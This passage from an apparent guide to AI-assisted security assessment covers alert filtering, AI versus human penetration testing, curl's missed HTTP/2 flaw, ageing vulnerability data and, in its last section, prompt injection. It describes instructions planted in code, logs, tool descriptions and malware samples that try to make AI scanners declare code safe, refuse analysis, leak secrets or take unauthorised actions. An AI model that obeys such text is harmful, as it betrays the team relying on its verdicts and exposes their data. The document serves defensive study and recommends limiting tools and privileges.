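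The same trade-off can occur within a single model, as it did when AWS asked models to prove that an attack works. *Sifting the Noise* (2026), which compares several AI agents as filters for scanner alerts, likewise warns that aggressive filtering can suppress true vulnerabilities.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied such filters at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. The study used 433 alerts that Tencent's own scanner had raised in its advertising software between September 2024 and June 2025. Two rounds of human review had found that 105 were real bugs and 328 were false alarms. Developers needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each alert, so checking all of them would take roughly 70 to 145 hours.

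The best filters combined a language model with conventional program analysis, which worked out what conditions would let the program reach the suspicious line. They removed 94% to 98% of the 328 false alarms, leaving 7 to 20. With every method tested, checking an alert took at most two minutes and cost at most 12 US cents.

Du and colleagues describe the recall of the best filters as high. With 105 real bugs, each percentage point of lost recall means about one real bug that no developer would see. The bugs involved using a null pointer, reading or writing outside a block of memory, or dividing by zero. The filters handled division by zero best and null pointers, the most common type, worst. A single recall figure can therefore hide a weakness in one type.

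The study probably overstates how well the filters would work in daily use. It excluded alerts with incomplete code or missing context, which are the ones a filter is most likely to misjudge. Its recall also counts only bugs the scanner had already reported. If a scanner reports 60% of a system's vulnerabilities and the filter keeps 90% of those, the team sees 54% of the total.

Vulnerabilities that a filter wrongly rejects are easier to recover than those the model never flagged, because the team still has the list of rejected findings. At Tencent, a second reviewer checks every alert that a developer dismisses as false. In the payment service example, the filter rejects about 35 findings, which one person could check in 6 to 12 hours at 10 to 20 minutes each. With thousands of rejected findings, the team could check a random sample, taking more from the types of flaw that would do the most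 damage. It should also record the number rejected, so that a reader of the coverage record can tell whether the model flagged nothing or the filter removed everything it flagged.

### AI agents and human testers on a live network

The vulnerabilities a penetration tester misses depend partly on which tools the tester can operate. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared ten professional testers with several AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Existing agents, including Codex, did worse than most of the professionals.

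ARTEMIS nevertheless missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten people found. They gained control of a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device that shows a computer's screen in a web browser and passes on keystrokes and mouse movements. ARTEMIS worked mainly through text commands and struggled with the graphical interface. It reported some minor faults in the device's settings and moved on. A reader of its report might have concluded that the device had only minor problems.

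The human testers also missed a vulnerability that ARTEMIS found. It was behind an old server's management page, which none of their browsers would open because the page's encryption was out of date. ARTEMIS connected from the command line, ignored the encryption problem and got in.

The comparison ranks testers but does not measure recall. It covers one network, and the agents used models from 2025. Newer models may well handle graphical interfaces better. Still, the two cases are a good reason to use both kinds of tester when a company can afford it, because the testers' mistakes had different causes. The coverage record for an agent's test should list the interfaces the agent could use, just as it lists the settings the team had no permission to read.

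### Curl's AI scans and the HTTP/2 flaw

Curl is a rare public example of what repeated AI scans can miss. A flaw found later counts as a miss only if it was already in the code during the scan. Curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, so some vulnerabilities found after a scan are new. The dates are clear for CVE-2026-92392, the upload flaw in curl's HTTP/2 code described in the last section.

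| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | Curl 8.12.0 comes out with the HTTP/2 flaw in it |
| 6 May 2026 | First scan with Anthropic's Mythos model: one vulnerability confirmed |
| 24 June 2026 | A new release fixes 18 vulnerabilities |
| 24 August 2026 | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security find nothing more |
| 25 August 2026 | The security company AISLE has sent 29 reports, of which six become CVE records |
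| 15 September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher reports the HTTP/2 flaw |
| 14 October 2026 | Curl 8.23.0 fixes it |

The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026) states that every release from 8.12.0 to 8.22.0 contained the flaw, and curl's *Changes in 8.12.0* (2025) gives the release date. The flaw was therefore 15 months old when Mythos first scanned the code and more than 19 months old when somebody reported it.

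Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations, on the grounds that it was dangerously good at finding security flaws. Somebody with access ran it on about 178,000 lines of curl's code and sent the maintainers the results. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Three others described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and the last was an ordinary bug. Mythos also reported about 20 further bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

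The scan report listed HTTP/2 among the areas covered and recorded "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found", meaning no errors in how the program uses memory. This was true of the scan's findings but not of curl itself, because the HTTP/2 flaw was a memory error in code the report listed as covered.

The release of 24 June fixed another flaw, which let a program reuse a connection after its security certificate settings had changed. SC Media's *Curl fixes 18 vulnerabilities, including a 25-year-old bug* dates the flaw to March 2001 and credits AISLE with finding it. The Mythos report had also listed connection reuse as covered, but AISLE's find suggests that the May scan missed this flaw too.

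Scans by other AI tools (AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security) had already led to 200 to 300 repairs in the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, and probably a dozen or more CVE records. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes Stenberg's post of 24 August, which said that Mythos could not find any more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE's 29 reports arrived within a day.

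Fort works for AISLE and presents this as a victory over larger companies. Only about one in five of the 29 reports became a CVE record. AISLE's tool had also scanned curl before and, unless these six flaws were new, had missed them. Nor did the tool get the HTTP/2 flaw fixed, as it was still in the release of 2 September. A fairer conclusion is that each tool stops finding vulnerabilities in curl at a different point, and that others remain when it does.

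The way the flaw works helps explain why so many searches may have failed. HTTP/2 allows several transfers to share one connection, and curl keeps a record in memory, called a handle, for each transfer. A malicious server could pause an upload, send part of a reply and then cancel the transfer while keeping the connection open. During cleanup, curl marked the transfer as ended in its HTTP/2 code, then sent the rest of the upload into the same connection. With no transfer registered, the HTTP/2 code could treat those bytes as a new request and store a pointer to the old handle. The application then released the handle, but curl kept using that memory, which could end up holding data from the server.

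Each of these actions looks reasonable alone. The mistake is in their order, and it appears only when a server behaves unusually. A model reading one function at a time would be unlikely to notice it. This is probably why particular scans missed it, but nobody has published a reason.

Luna Tong, the Anthropic researcher who reported the flaw, was using the company's OSS Scanner. Stenberg (2026) presumes in *A UAF turned RCE* that AI models were involved, but in *curl on OSS-Scanner* he doubts that Anthropic officially says which model the service uses. If it was Mythos, the model found a flaw in September that it had missed in May, perhaps because of different instructions, more computing time or luck. Otherwise, the case shows a difference between models. Either way, the maintainers could not have predicted in August which further scan would find the flaw.

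The empty lists in August were fair evidence that severe flaws in curl are rare, because they came from several tools and followed decades of testing and human review. Before this vulnerability, curl had published only two of high severity since 2021, and the other 23 fixed in the October release were all rated low. Still, the lists were not good evidence that curl had no severe flaws. Stenberg attributes 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed by mid-November to mistakes that a language with built-in memory protection would probably have prevented.

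The payment company's code is private, no outside researchers have searched it, and the assessment may be the first time any model has read it. If one scan of its 1,200 files returns an empty list, that result deserves considerably less confidence than curl's empty lists, which came three weeks before the discovery of curl's worst flaw in years.

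## Outdated knowledge and results that age

Curl's developers learned of the HTTP/2 flaw three weeks after the scans returned empty lists, but the flaw was already in the code when the scans ran. A correct result can also become wrong before somebody acts on it, because researchers publish new vulnerabilities, suppliers release fixes, certificates expire and developers change the code.

### Four dates in one report

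A report on the payment service depends on four dates that are easy to confuse. The model's training data ends at the training cut-off. The sources it searches, such as a copy of the public vulnerability records, have their own date of last update. The snapshot shows the service on the day of collection, and someone reads the report later.

| Date | Event | What the assessment can miss after this date |
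|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The model's training data ends | New vulnerabilities, versions and rules, unless the tool looks them up |
| 16 February 2026 | The tool last updates its copy of the vulnerability records | New and corrected records |
| 1 March 2026 | The team takes the snapshot | Changes to the payment service |
| 31 May 2026 | A manager reads the report | |

Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw in the service's PDF library on 10 November 2025. The flaw is missing from the model's training data, but a search finds it in the tool's copy of the records. A flaw in the encryption library becomes public on 24 February. It is already public on the day of the snapshot, but it is in neither the training data nor the tool's copy. On 12 March a developer replaces the login code, and on 20 April a supplier announces a flaw in the database software.

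The report that the manager opens on 31 May covers only one of these four events, the PDF flaw. If the cover dates the assessment 1 March, the manager cannot tell that the report's vulnerability information ends 13 days before that date.

The dates can fall in a different order. For example, if a tool queries the live records on 5 March, its source date is later than the snapshot. The training cut-off is also approximate, because a record from the last weeks before it may appear in very few training texts. The team should take the cut-off from the developer's documentation, because a model may give the wrong date for its own cut-off.

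### How old knowledge enters a finding

| Outdated knowledge | Error in the finding | Does a live lookup cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned that a version was vulnerable | It reports a flaw that the supplier has fixed | Usually, unless the fix left the version number unchanged |
| The model's training predates a vulnerability | It calls the component safe | Yes, if a public record lists the affected versions |
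| The model learned a rule that has since changed | It applies the wrong requirement or deadline | Only if the page it finds is up to date |
| The search tool reads a cached index | It presents an old answer as today's | Only if the lookup bypasses the cache |
| A supplier's certificate or audit report has expired | It marks the requirement as met | Partly, because the newer document may not be public |

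Version numbers can mislead even a tool with live access. A Linux distribution can fix a flaw in a program without changing the program's version number (IPinfo, *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't*, 2026). A model that looks up the number will then report a flaw that the server no longer has. The distribution's security notices usually show whether the flaw has been fixed.

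Official guidance can go out of date within weeks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), dated 26 May, states that US federal civilian agencies must fix flaws on the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities within two weeks. CISA, which keeps the list, dropped its fixed deadlines in June, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). After that change, a model could give an outdated deadline even when accurately quoting a recent official document.

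A live lookup can also lead to an outdated official page. On 5 June, seven weeks after NIST stopped trying to analyse every record, NIST's *CVE FAQs* still described the NVD as responsible for analysing each one. An assessor who needs a current rule should check when it took effect and look for later announcements from the same body.

Suppose the payment company's hosting supplier sends a security certificate that expired on 31 January 2026 and an audit report covering 2024. Similarity search can still return both because they contain the right statements and it ranks passages by meaning, not age. The model may not have today's date unless the tool supplies it. A simple program that extracts expiry dates and compares them with the current date is more reliable here than a model's judgement. The certifier's public register, if there is one, can show whether the supplier renewed the certificate.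 The team will probably have to ask the supplier for a newer audit report.

### Vulnerabilities newer than the training data

A training cut-off limits what a model can recall, but not necessarily what it can find by reading code. The Antaeus study offers a small test of this. The table compares its seven vulnerabilities that became public after the models' training with the 28 older ones.

| Model and set-up | Older flaws found, of 28 | Newer flaws found, of 7 |
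|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, project context | 16 (57%) | 4 (57%) |
| Opus 4.7, single functions | 8 (29%) | 1 (14%) |
| GPT-5.4, project context | 12 (43%) | 2 (29%) |
| GPT-5.4, single functions | 5 (18%) | 3 (43%) |

Across the four rows, the models found 37% of the older flaws and 36% of the newer ones. Seven flaws are too few to rule out a real difference, and the rows are not independent because they concern the same code. Still, the totals do not suggest that the models relied mainly on memory. AI tools also found previously unpublished flaws in curl during 2026, which supports the same view.

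The Antaeus study did not test knowledge of which library versions are vulnerable or what a current rule requires. However carefully a model reads its input, it cannot supply such facts if they are missing from that input and newer than its training data. In Churilov's package test, for example, models still had outdated knowledge and recommended package names that had previously hosted malware.

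### What the NVD still covers

The usefulness of a live lookup depends on the database behind it. The NVD copies new CVE records within about an hour, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The delay comes afterwards, during enrichment, when analysts add NIST's own details. These include the lists of affected versions that many tools need to match a record with the software in a snapshot. NIST has been the only federal source of these lists since CISA stopped compiling its own in December 2024.

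NIST's backlog began when a contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024. It grew from about 13,000 records that June to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST had planned to clear it by the end of September 2024. The Inspector General calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that NIST moved about 29,000 old records to "Not Scheduled" in April 2026.

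NIST still gives some records priority, and it aims to enrich those for exploited flaws within a day, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software*. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of other records, which it schedules as its resources allow. NIST used to re-examine every enriched record that changed, but now does so only when it learns of a change that materially affects its analysis.

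An assessment tool can check the status of a vulnerability record before relying on the record. In NIST's *Vulnerability Status*, "Not Scheduled" means NIST has no current plan to enrich the record. The data that programs download uses the older label "Deferred" for this status. "Modified After Enrichment" means the record has changed since NIST analysed it, so the list of affected versions may be wrong. When a version search finds nothing, the tool should also search records with either status by product name and check the supplier's own notices.

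Counts of these labels are easy to misread. Jericho (2026), in *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, counted 123,755 "Not Scheduled" records on 15 April and 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 77,000 had gone. NIST had announced that it would move a large group of older records to "Modified After Enrichment" in batches. The count fell in steps of just under 20,000, so the drop probably reflects relabelling and is not evidence that analysts caught up.

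Poleg's *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated* reports that NIST gave its own severity scores to over 90% of new vulnerability records in early 2024 but only about an eighth by mid-2026. The share fell partly because NIST decided in April not to duplicate submitters' scores, and most records still have a score from some source.

The delay before NIST enriches a vulnerability record varies too much for one typical figure to be useful. On 11 June, the 20 latest scores on NIST's *NVD Dashboard* all belonged to records published in the previous two days, 16 of them for Microsoft or Adobe products, but that list excludes records still waiting for a score. Before the new policy, NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich 34% of the 226 exploited vulnerabilities that the Inspector General examined. Records marked "Not Scheduled" have no expected enrichment date.

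### CVE volumes in 2026

The number of CVE records has exceeded successive forecasts. In June, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, raised its forecast for 2026 from 59,427 to about 66,000, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026). The total passed 66,000 by mid-September. On 14 November, the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 records for the year, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 the day before.

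The number of records rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google data reported by Help Net Security. IPinfo puts the number for October above 17,000.

A new article can contain an old number. On 19 November, *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gave a forecast of 96,000 CVE records for the whole year, which CVE.ICU's count had exceeded five days earlier. A model that selects the newest page would repeat the outdated forecast, so an assessor should check the date of the count as well as the date of the article.

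The number of vulnerabilities has probably grown more slowly than the number of records. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation, notes that the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue CVE numbers, which by itself raises the number of records. FIRST names AI-assisted research as another cause of the increase. A model whose training ended in September 2025 would lack roughly 110,000 records published by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025.

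### How a clean result ages

Suppose the payment service's components had no known vulnerabilities on 1 March. To estimate how long that result will stay valid, the team counts the vulnerabilities published over the past year that affected those components and that an attacker could have reached. It finds five, or about 0.1 a week.

If new ones arrive independently at a constant rate *λ*, the chance that none appears in *t* weeks is e^(−*λt*). To see why, divide the period into *n* short intervals. Each has a chance of about *λt*/*n* of containing a new vulnerability, so the chance that all of them are free of one is (1 − *λt*/*n*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, this approaches e^(−*λt*). For the 13 weeks from 1 March to 31 May,

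e^(−0.1 × 13) = e^(−1.3) = 0.27.

The chance that the clean result still holds drops to 50% after about seven weeks and to 27% by the time the manager opens the report.

Both assumptions are rough. If the rate were twice as high, in line with the growth in monthly records between January and August, the chance of no new vulnerabilities in 13 weeks would be 7%. But suppliers often publish vulnerabilities in batches, as curl did with 18 on 24 June. If the service's vulnerabilities always came in pairs, with the original average of 0.1 a week, a pair would arrive every 20 weeks on average, and the chance of none in 13 weeks would be e^(−0.65), or 52%.

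Changes to the service add to the risk. Suppose the developers make ten changes a week and one change in 200 introduces a vulnerability. That adds 0.05 vulnerabilities a week, which raises the total rate from 0.10 to 0.15, and the chance that nothing new has appeared after 13 weeks falls to e^(−1.95), or 14%. A change of settings can also introduce a vulnerability. For example, the program that downloads shop logos becomes vulnerable as soon as somebody deletes the network policy that protects it.

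Findings also become outdated. If developers fix a confirmed flaw in April, a manager who reads the report in May will learn of a problem that no longer exists.

### From disclosure to exploitation

Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a new vulnerability vary widely. VulnCheck's median time from publication to first exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Clubic. An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Carrier Management (2026) that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026) cites an average of seven days in 2025, down from 63 in 2018, from Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

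These companies cannot all be measuring the same thing. They may differ in whether they report an average or a median, whether they start counting when a record is published or when a fix is released, and which attempted attacks they count. Recent figures can also be too low. If an analyst groups vulnerabilities by publication date, one published in August 2026 cannot show a 120-day delay by mid-November.

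All three companies nevertheless report faster exploitation, and individual cases show that attackers can act within days. Help Net Security reports that an AI agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its disclosure and five more groups within seven. In another case, VulnCheck published flaws in a controller for supermarket refrigerators, and its decoy systems recorded the first attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the NVD.

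Most vulnerabilities are never exploited. VulnCheck puts the exploited share at around 1.4%, which is higher than Google's figure of one in 431. The short average delay before exploitation applies only to the vulnerabilities that attackers use, so it is a reason to identify those quickly but not to treat every new record as an emergency.

Knowing about a vulnerability helps only if someone installs the fix. PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released a fix for a serious flaw called PHP2Shell on 21 October. Five days later, CISA listed it as exploited. IPinfo tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version on 22 October. On networks where the hosting company installs updates, 96% of these sites showed a fixed version within two days. On cloud servers that their owners maintain, only 13% did, rising to 23% after two weeks. Some of the remaining servers may have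 been fixed without a change in version number, though IPinfo excluded those whose version label named a distribution.

### When to reassess

A fixed schedule alone is a poor way to decide when to repeat an assessment. To keep the probability that a result is still valid above a chosen level *P*, the team would have to repeat the assessment within −ln(*P*)/*λ* weeks, where *λ* is the average number of new vulnerabilities per week. If *λ* is 0.1 and *P* is 90%, that is about every seven days. Few companies can repeat a full assessment weekly, but a program can easily compare a list of components with new vulnerability records every day. The payment company can then do further work only when an event casts doubt on part of the old result.

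| Trigger | What to recheck | When |
|---|---|---|
| A new record names a component of the service | The version in use and whether attackers can reach the flaw | Next working day if the component faces the internet, otherwise within a week |
| CISA or the supplier reports attacks on a component | The same points, and the logs for signs of a break-in | The same day |
| Developers change login, payments, permissions or network rules | The changed part and everything that relies on it | Before release |
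| A certificate or audit report expires | The requirement it supported | A month before expiry |
| The CVE Program rejects or corrects a record | Every finding that cites it | At the next weekly check |
| A clearly better model or tool appears | Unchanged code where a flaw would do most damage | At the next planned assessment |

These deadlines are judgements for a payment service, and a company with less to lose could allow more time. The trigger for rejected records would catch findings based on the fabricated SQLite records in reports written before those records were rejected. The trigger for better tools is based on curl's experience, where a later search found a serious flaw in code that earlier scans had covered.

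A security fix changes the service and can break it. IPinfo mentions a November outage at the US National Security Agency in which, according to the Director of National Intelligence, patching kept some systems from coming back up. The payment company should test even urgent fixes before installing them.

### The cost of continuous assessment

Continuous assessment shortens the time before the team notices a problem, but each check produces findings that people have to read. Suppose a model reviews the whole payment service every night and adds three new false findings each time, partly because its output varies between runs. At 15 minutes each, rejecting them takes about 270 hours a year, compared with 36 hours for four full assessments a year with 36 false findings each. Nightly reviews cut the average wait until the next check from about six and a half weeks to half a day.

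Many large companies already have more findings than they can check. In a survey by ProjectDiscovery, which sells vulnerability scanning tools, nearly half of the security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees closed findings or lowered their priority without fully verifying them. Help Net Security reports that most large companies had a backlog of more than 1,000 findings, and about a quarter had more than 10,000.

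In the survey, teams with five or more sources of findings were nearly twice as likely to skip full verification as teams with one or two. This does not show that extra tools cause the problem, because larger companies may have both more tools and more systems. Still, it suggests that it is unwise to add a source of findings without adding time to check them.

Some of the unchecked findings are probably real. Among the teams that skipped full verification, 57% said that at least three-quarters of the findings they did check were real. They may have checked the most plausible ones first, in which case the rest would be less likely to be real. But even if only one in ten were real, a company with 1,000 unchecked findings would be ignoring 100 real problems.

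Alerts about changed severity scores can add noise. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had two specialists independently rate each of 69 vulnerabilities, and they agreed on every part of the rating for only eight. A new score may therefore reflect a different analyst rather than a greater danger.

For the payment service, the best compromise is to automate the narrow checks and run the broad ones less often. A program can match the component list against new records every day. This step has to be automatic because, at the October rate of more than 17,000 records a month, a person spending one minute on each would need over 280 hours a month. A model can review each code change together with the functions that call the changed code, and the team can repeat the full assessment perhaps twice a year or after a major redesign. If the number of unchecked findings still grows each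 week, the team should limit the daily checks to internet-facing systems until it has caught up.

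## Prompt injection through the assessed material

Most of the errors described so far are accidental. In prompt injection, someone who can add text to the assessed material causes an error on purpose by writing something the model will treat as an instruction. Security work is an unusually easy target for this.

A model that examines a suspicious program, a stranger's code contribution or a log of attempted break-ins has to read text that an adversary may have written. A model that summarises a company's own meeting notes rarely faces this risk. The writer often gains from a wrong answer, since an attacker wants malware to pass and a supplier wants to keep a customer. The assessing tool may also hold things worth stealing. For the payment service, these include read access to the cloud account and a list of unfixed flaws.

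### Instructions and data in one stream

When a team asks a model about the refund function, the tool joins the team's standing instructions, the question and the files that the search returned into one sequence of tokens. The model predicts what comes next from the whole sequence. Labels can mark where a file begins and ends, but they are tokens in the same sequence. No separate mechanism enforces these boundaries, so whether the model observes them depends on its training.

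*LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by the software security foundation OWASP, uses the term prompt injection for any prompt that changes a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. NIST's classification of attacks on AI systems (2025) has a narrower category called indirect prompt injection, in which a third party controls something the model reads but never uses the application directly. The victim is often the model's own user, which in an assessment means the assessment team or its client.

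OWASP adds that injected text can work even if people can't see it, as long as the model processes it. An assessor who opens a supplier's PDF and notices nothing odd has therefore checked only the visible page. The log of the exact text the model received is a better place to look.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, as in AWS's example of safe code that looks vulnerable. The database interprets the command before inserting the visitor's text, so it treats that text only as a value.

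NIST calls the flaw in language models similar to the one behind SQL injection, because the models also receive data and instructions through one channel. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) accepts the resemblance but warns against expecting a similar fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, NCSC technical director David C points out that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as programmers can prevent SQL injection.

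Prompt injection is hard to prevent partly because the model has to interpret the material it assesses. With a parameterised query, a database can store a customer's name without interpreting it, so the name can't run as a command. But when a model checks whether a supplier's policy meets a requirement, the policy's words have to affect its answer, and there is no known way to guarantee that they have no other effect. Developers mark outside text as data, run detectors for suspicious wording and train models to give the user's instructions priority. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

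David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". A team should therefore design its assessment to limit the damage when an injection succeeds. If the team cannot accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the task.

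### Entry points

| Material | Who may have written it | When a model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Code comments and text inside programs | Outside contributors and the authors of public libraries | Code review |
| Documentation | The same people | Code review, or when an agent looks up how the software works |
| Log entries | Anyone who can send the service a request, because logs record parts of requests | Alert triage |
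| Web pages | The page's owner and anyone who can comment on it | When an agent looks up a vulnerability |
| Supplier documents | A supplier that wants to pass the review | Document review |
| Malware samples | The attacker | Malware analysis |

Even if the payment company's own staff wrote all 1,200 files, the service's libraries and logs contain text from outsiders. Retrieval does not filter this text out. NIST cites research in which a single planted document influenced the answers of a system that searched a whole collection.

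Injected text can also reach an agent through instruction files and tool descriptions. Many coding agents automatically load a file from the project folder that normally contains the owner's guidance on how to work with the code. They also read a description of each tool they can use. If a stranger can supply either one, the stranger's text reaches the model with the same authority as the owner's.

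Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports on a study of 542,207 open-source components that the security vendor Ox Security conducted between July and October 2026. Ox found prompt injection or tool poisoning, meaning hostile text in a tool's description, in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. MCP servers are programs that offer tools to an agent. Ox also found one or the other in 26% of flagged agent skills, which are packages of instructions for an agent. Both percentages cover only flagged components, so they do not show how common such text is overall.

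### Instructions and false statements

Suppose someone writes a comment above the refund function saying that another server has already checked the customer's permission, when no such check exists. The model may rely on this false statement and call the function safe, and a human reviewer in a hurry might make the same mistake. If the comment were instead an instruction telling AI reviewers to leave the function out of their findings, a human reviewer who saw it would probably become suspicious at once.

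These problems need different remedies. A model that never obeyed text in a file would not follow the second comment, but the first could still mislead it because its task is to use what the file contains. To catch a false statement, the team has to check it against something the statement's author does not control, such as the other server's code. The fabricated SQLite records were also false data, and they misled people and tools without containing any instructions.

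A misleading description can be enough to cause harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious npm Dependency Linked to AI Assisted Commit Targets Crypto Wallets* describes packages that, according to the security company ReversingLabs, attackers had designed to appeal to AI coding assistants. In February 2026, a commit reportedly co-authored by Claude Opus added one of these packages, disguised as a validation tool, to an automated trading program. The package could steal secrets and give attackers access to funds.

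An agent can also act on instructions in text that was not meant as an attack. A project's documentation may list commands that developers should run before using the software. If an agent runs them during a read-only assessment, it has taken an unauthorised action. Limiting the agent's tools prevents such actions whether or not an attacker wrote the text.

### Changed verdicts, disclosed data and unauthorised actions

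An injection can change the result of an assessment. Instructions in a supplier's document might lead the model to mark a missing backup test as complete, or to omit an unfavourable paragraph from its summary. NIST lists incorrect summaries and suppressed information among the possible effects. This attack works even on a model that has no tools. An injection that makes the model refuse the task may be just as harmful, because a badly designed scanner will treat the lack of an answer as a lack of findings.

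An injection can also leak data if the process that reads the hostile text can access private information and send it out, for example through a web request or a comment that the attacker can read. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

When the model is an agent, the injection can make it use its tools in unauthorised ways, such as changing a file, closing an alert or approving a contribution. To estimate the possible damage, David C suggests imagining that the attacker had direct access to the same tools. If the payment company's triage agent is allowed to change network rules, a single hostile log entry could at worst expose the refund server, whereas if the agent is only allowed to add a note to an alert, the worst outcome is a misleading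 note.

NIST also describes injections that make a system slow or unusable, for example by giving the model a time-consuming task. If the service charges by use, the attack also costs the victim money.

### Malware and packages that address AI tools

Attackers have been putting such text into malware since at least the middle of 2025. The table covers five cases.

| Case | Purpose of the text | Did it work? |
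|---|---|---|
| Skynet, a malware sample | Obtain a verdict of "no malware" | No, on the two models tested |
| A false extension for a code checker | Persuade the model that the code is safe | Unknown |
| Shai-Hulud, a worm in npm packages | Make the model refuse to analyse the file | In some of the set-ups tested |
| SANDWORM_MODE, malware aimed at developers | Make a coding assistant collect credentials | Not established |
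| TrapDoor, a group of malicious packages | Make a coding assistant find and send out secrets | Not established |

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes Skynet, a malware sample uploaded anonymously to the malware-checking site VirusTotal in early June 2025. The program seemed unfinished, and the researchers considered its injected text crude. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored it and continued their analysis. The test covered only two models from 2025, but the sample shows that malware authors were already taking AI analysts into account.

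The fake extension appeared on the npm registry under a name resembling that of a popular package. Koi, a security company, reported in November 2025 that its code contained an instruction and a false assurance that the code was safe. The program never used this text, so the text's only purpose was to influence a reader. The package stole passwords and keys from the computers it was installed on, and developers had downloaded it nearly 17,000 times. Koi does not know whether the text fooled any scanner, and the download count is not evidence that it did. Another security project had flagged version 1.1.6 in February 2024, but vulnerability databases did not extend the warning to later versions and npm left the package available, which may have mattered more than the text in the code.

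The Shai-Hulud sample was designed to prevent any verdict by opening with text that resembled material AI companies' safety filters block. In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, a study for JFrog, Cohen (2026) gave the file to several models in the ways that people normally use them. Every set-up with Claude refused. Gemini refused when Cohen's team called it from a program but detected the malware in its chat version. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malware and the planted text.

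Cohen found that some of the blocked models had already started to describe the malware when the safety filter replaced their answer with a refusal, so a more capable model would not have solved the problem. The results apply to settings in June 2026, which the companies may have changed since. Cohen does not report that any company's scanner let the worm through. The risk to a team depends mainly on how its scanner handles a refusal.

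The last two cases target coding assistants. According to SC Media, SANDWORM_MODE installs a fake tool whose description contains instructions for the assistant to collect keys and password files. Bitcoinist's *Crypto Developers Under Siege As 'TrapDoor' Malware Hits Supply Chain* (2026) reports that TrapDoor involved 34 malicious packages in 384 versions. Socket, the security company that discovered it, said TrapDoor's hidden text was meant to make assistants run what looked like routine security scans, which would find secrets and send them out. A security agent could be especially vulnerable to this disguise because running scans is part of its normal work.

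*Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon warned in August that attackers were beginning to probe AI-based code systems. Such reports are better evidence of what attackers are trying than of how often they succeed. Several of the companies that publish such warnings sell detection products, which gives them a reason to emphasise the threat. But successful attacks are harder to count than failed ones, because a scanner misled by hostile text may report nothing unusual.

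### Separating reading from acting

The most reliable defences limit what the assessing process can do, whatever the model outputs. NIST suggests using several models with different permissions, or letting models reach untrusted sources only through well-defined interfaces.

The payment company could have a model with no access to tools read a stranger's contribution. The model would fill in a form with the file, the line, the type of flaw and a severity, choosing each from a fixed set of allowed values. An ordinary program would reject any other output and pass valid forms to the system that opens tickets. Hostile text could still make the model fill in the form wrongly, but it could not make the model open a network connection. The form should not include a free-text description for a second model to read, because the description could contain an injected instruction.

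A model that processes information from someone should have no more privileges than that person, a rule David C cites from an online discussion. An outside contributor cannot read the payment company's cloud settings, so the model that reads the contribution should not be able to read them either.

This rule conflicts with the need for context, because a model may need the network policy to judge whether the code that downloads shop logos is vulnerable. The team can reduce the conflict by copying that one policy into the assessment and giving the model no access to the rest of the account. The copied policy is still private, so the process should also be able to send data only to the model's provider and an internal results folder.

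The team should also remove passwords and keys from the snapshot before a model reads it, and should not give the assessing process the login the team uses for other work. Connecting to a commercial model requires a key too, but a separate program can hold that key and forward the requests. Hiding a secret from the agent may not be enough if the agent can run commands on the machine that holds it.

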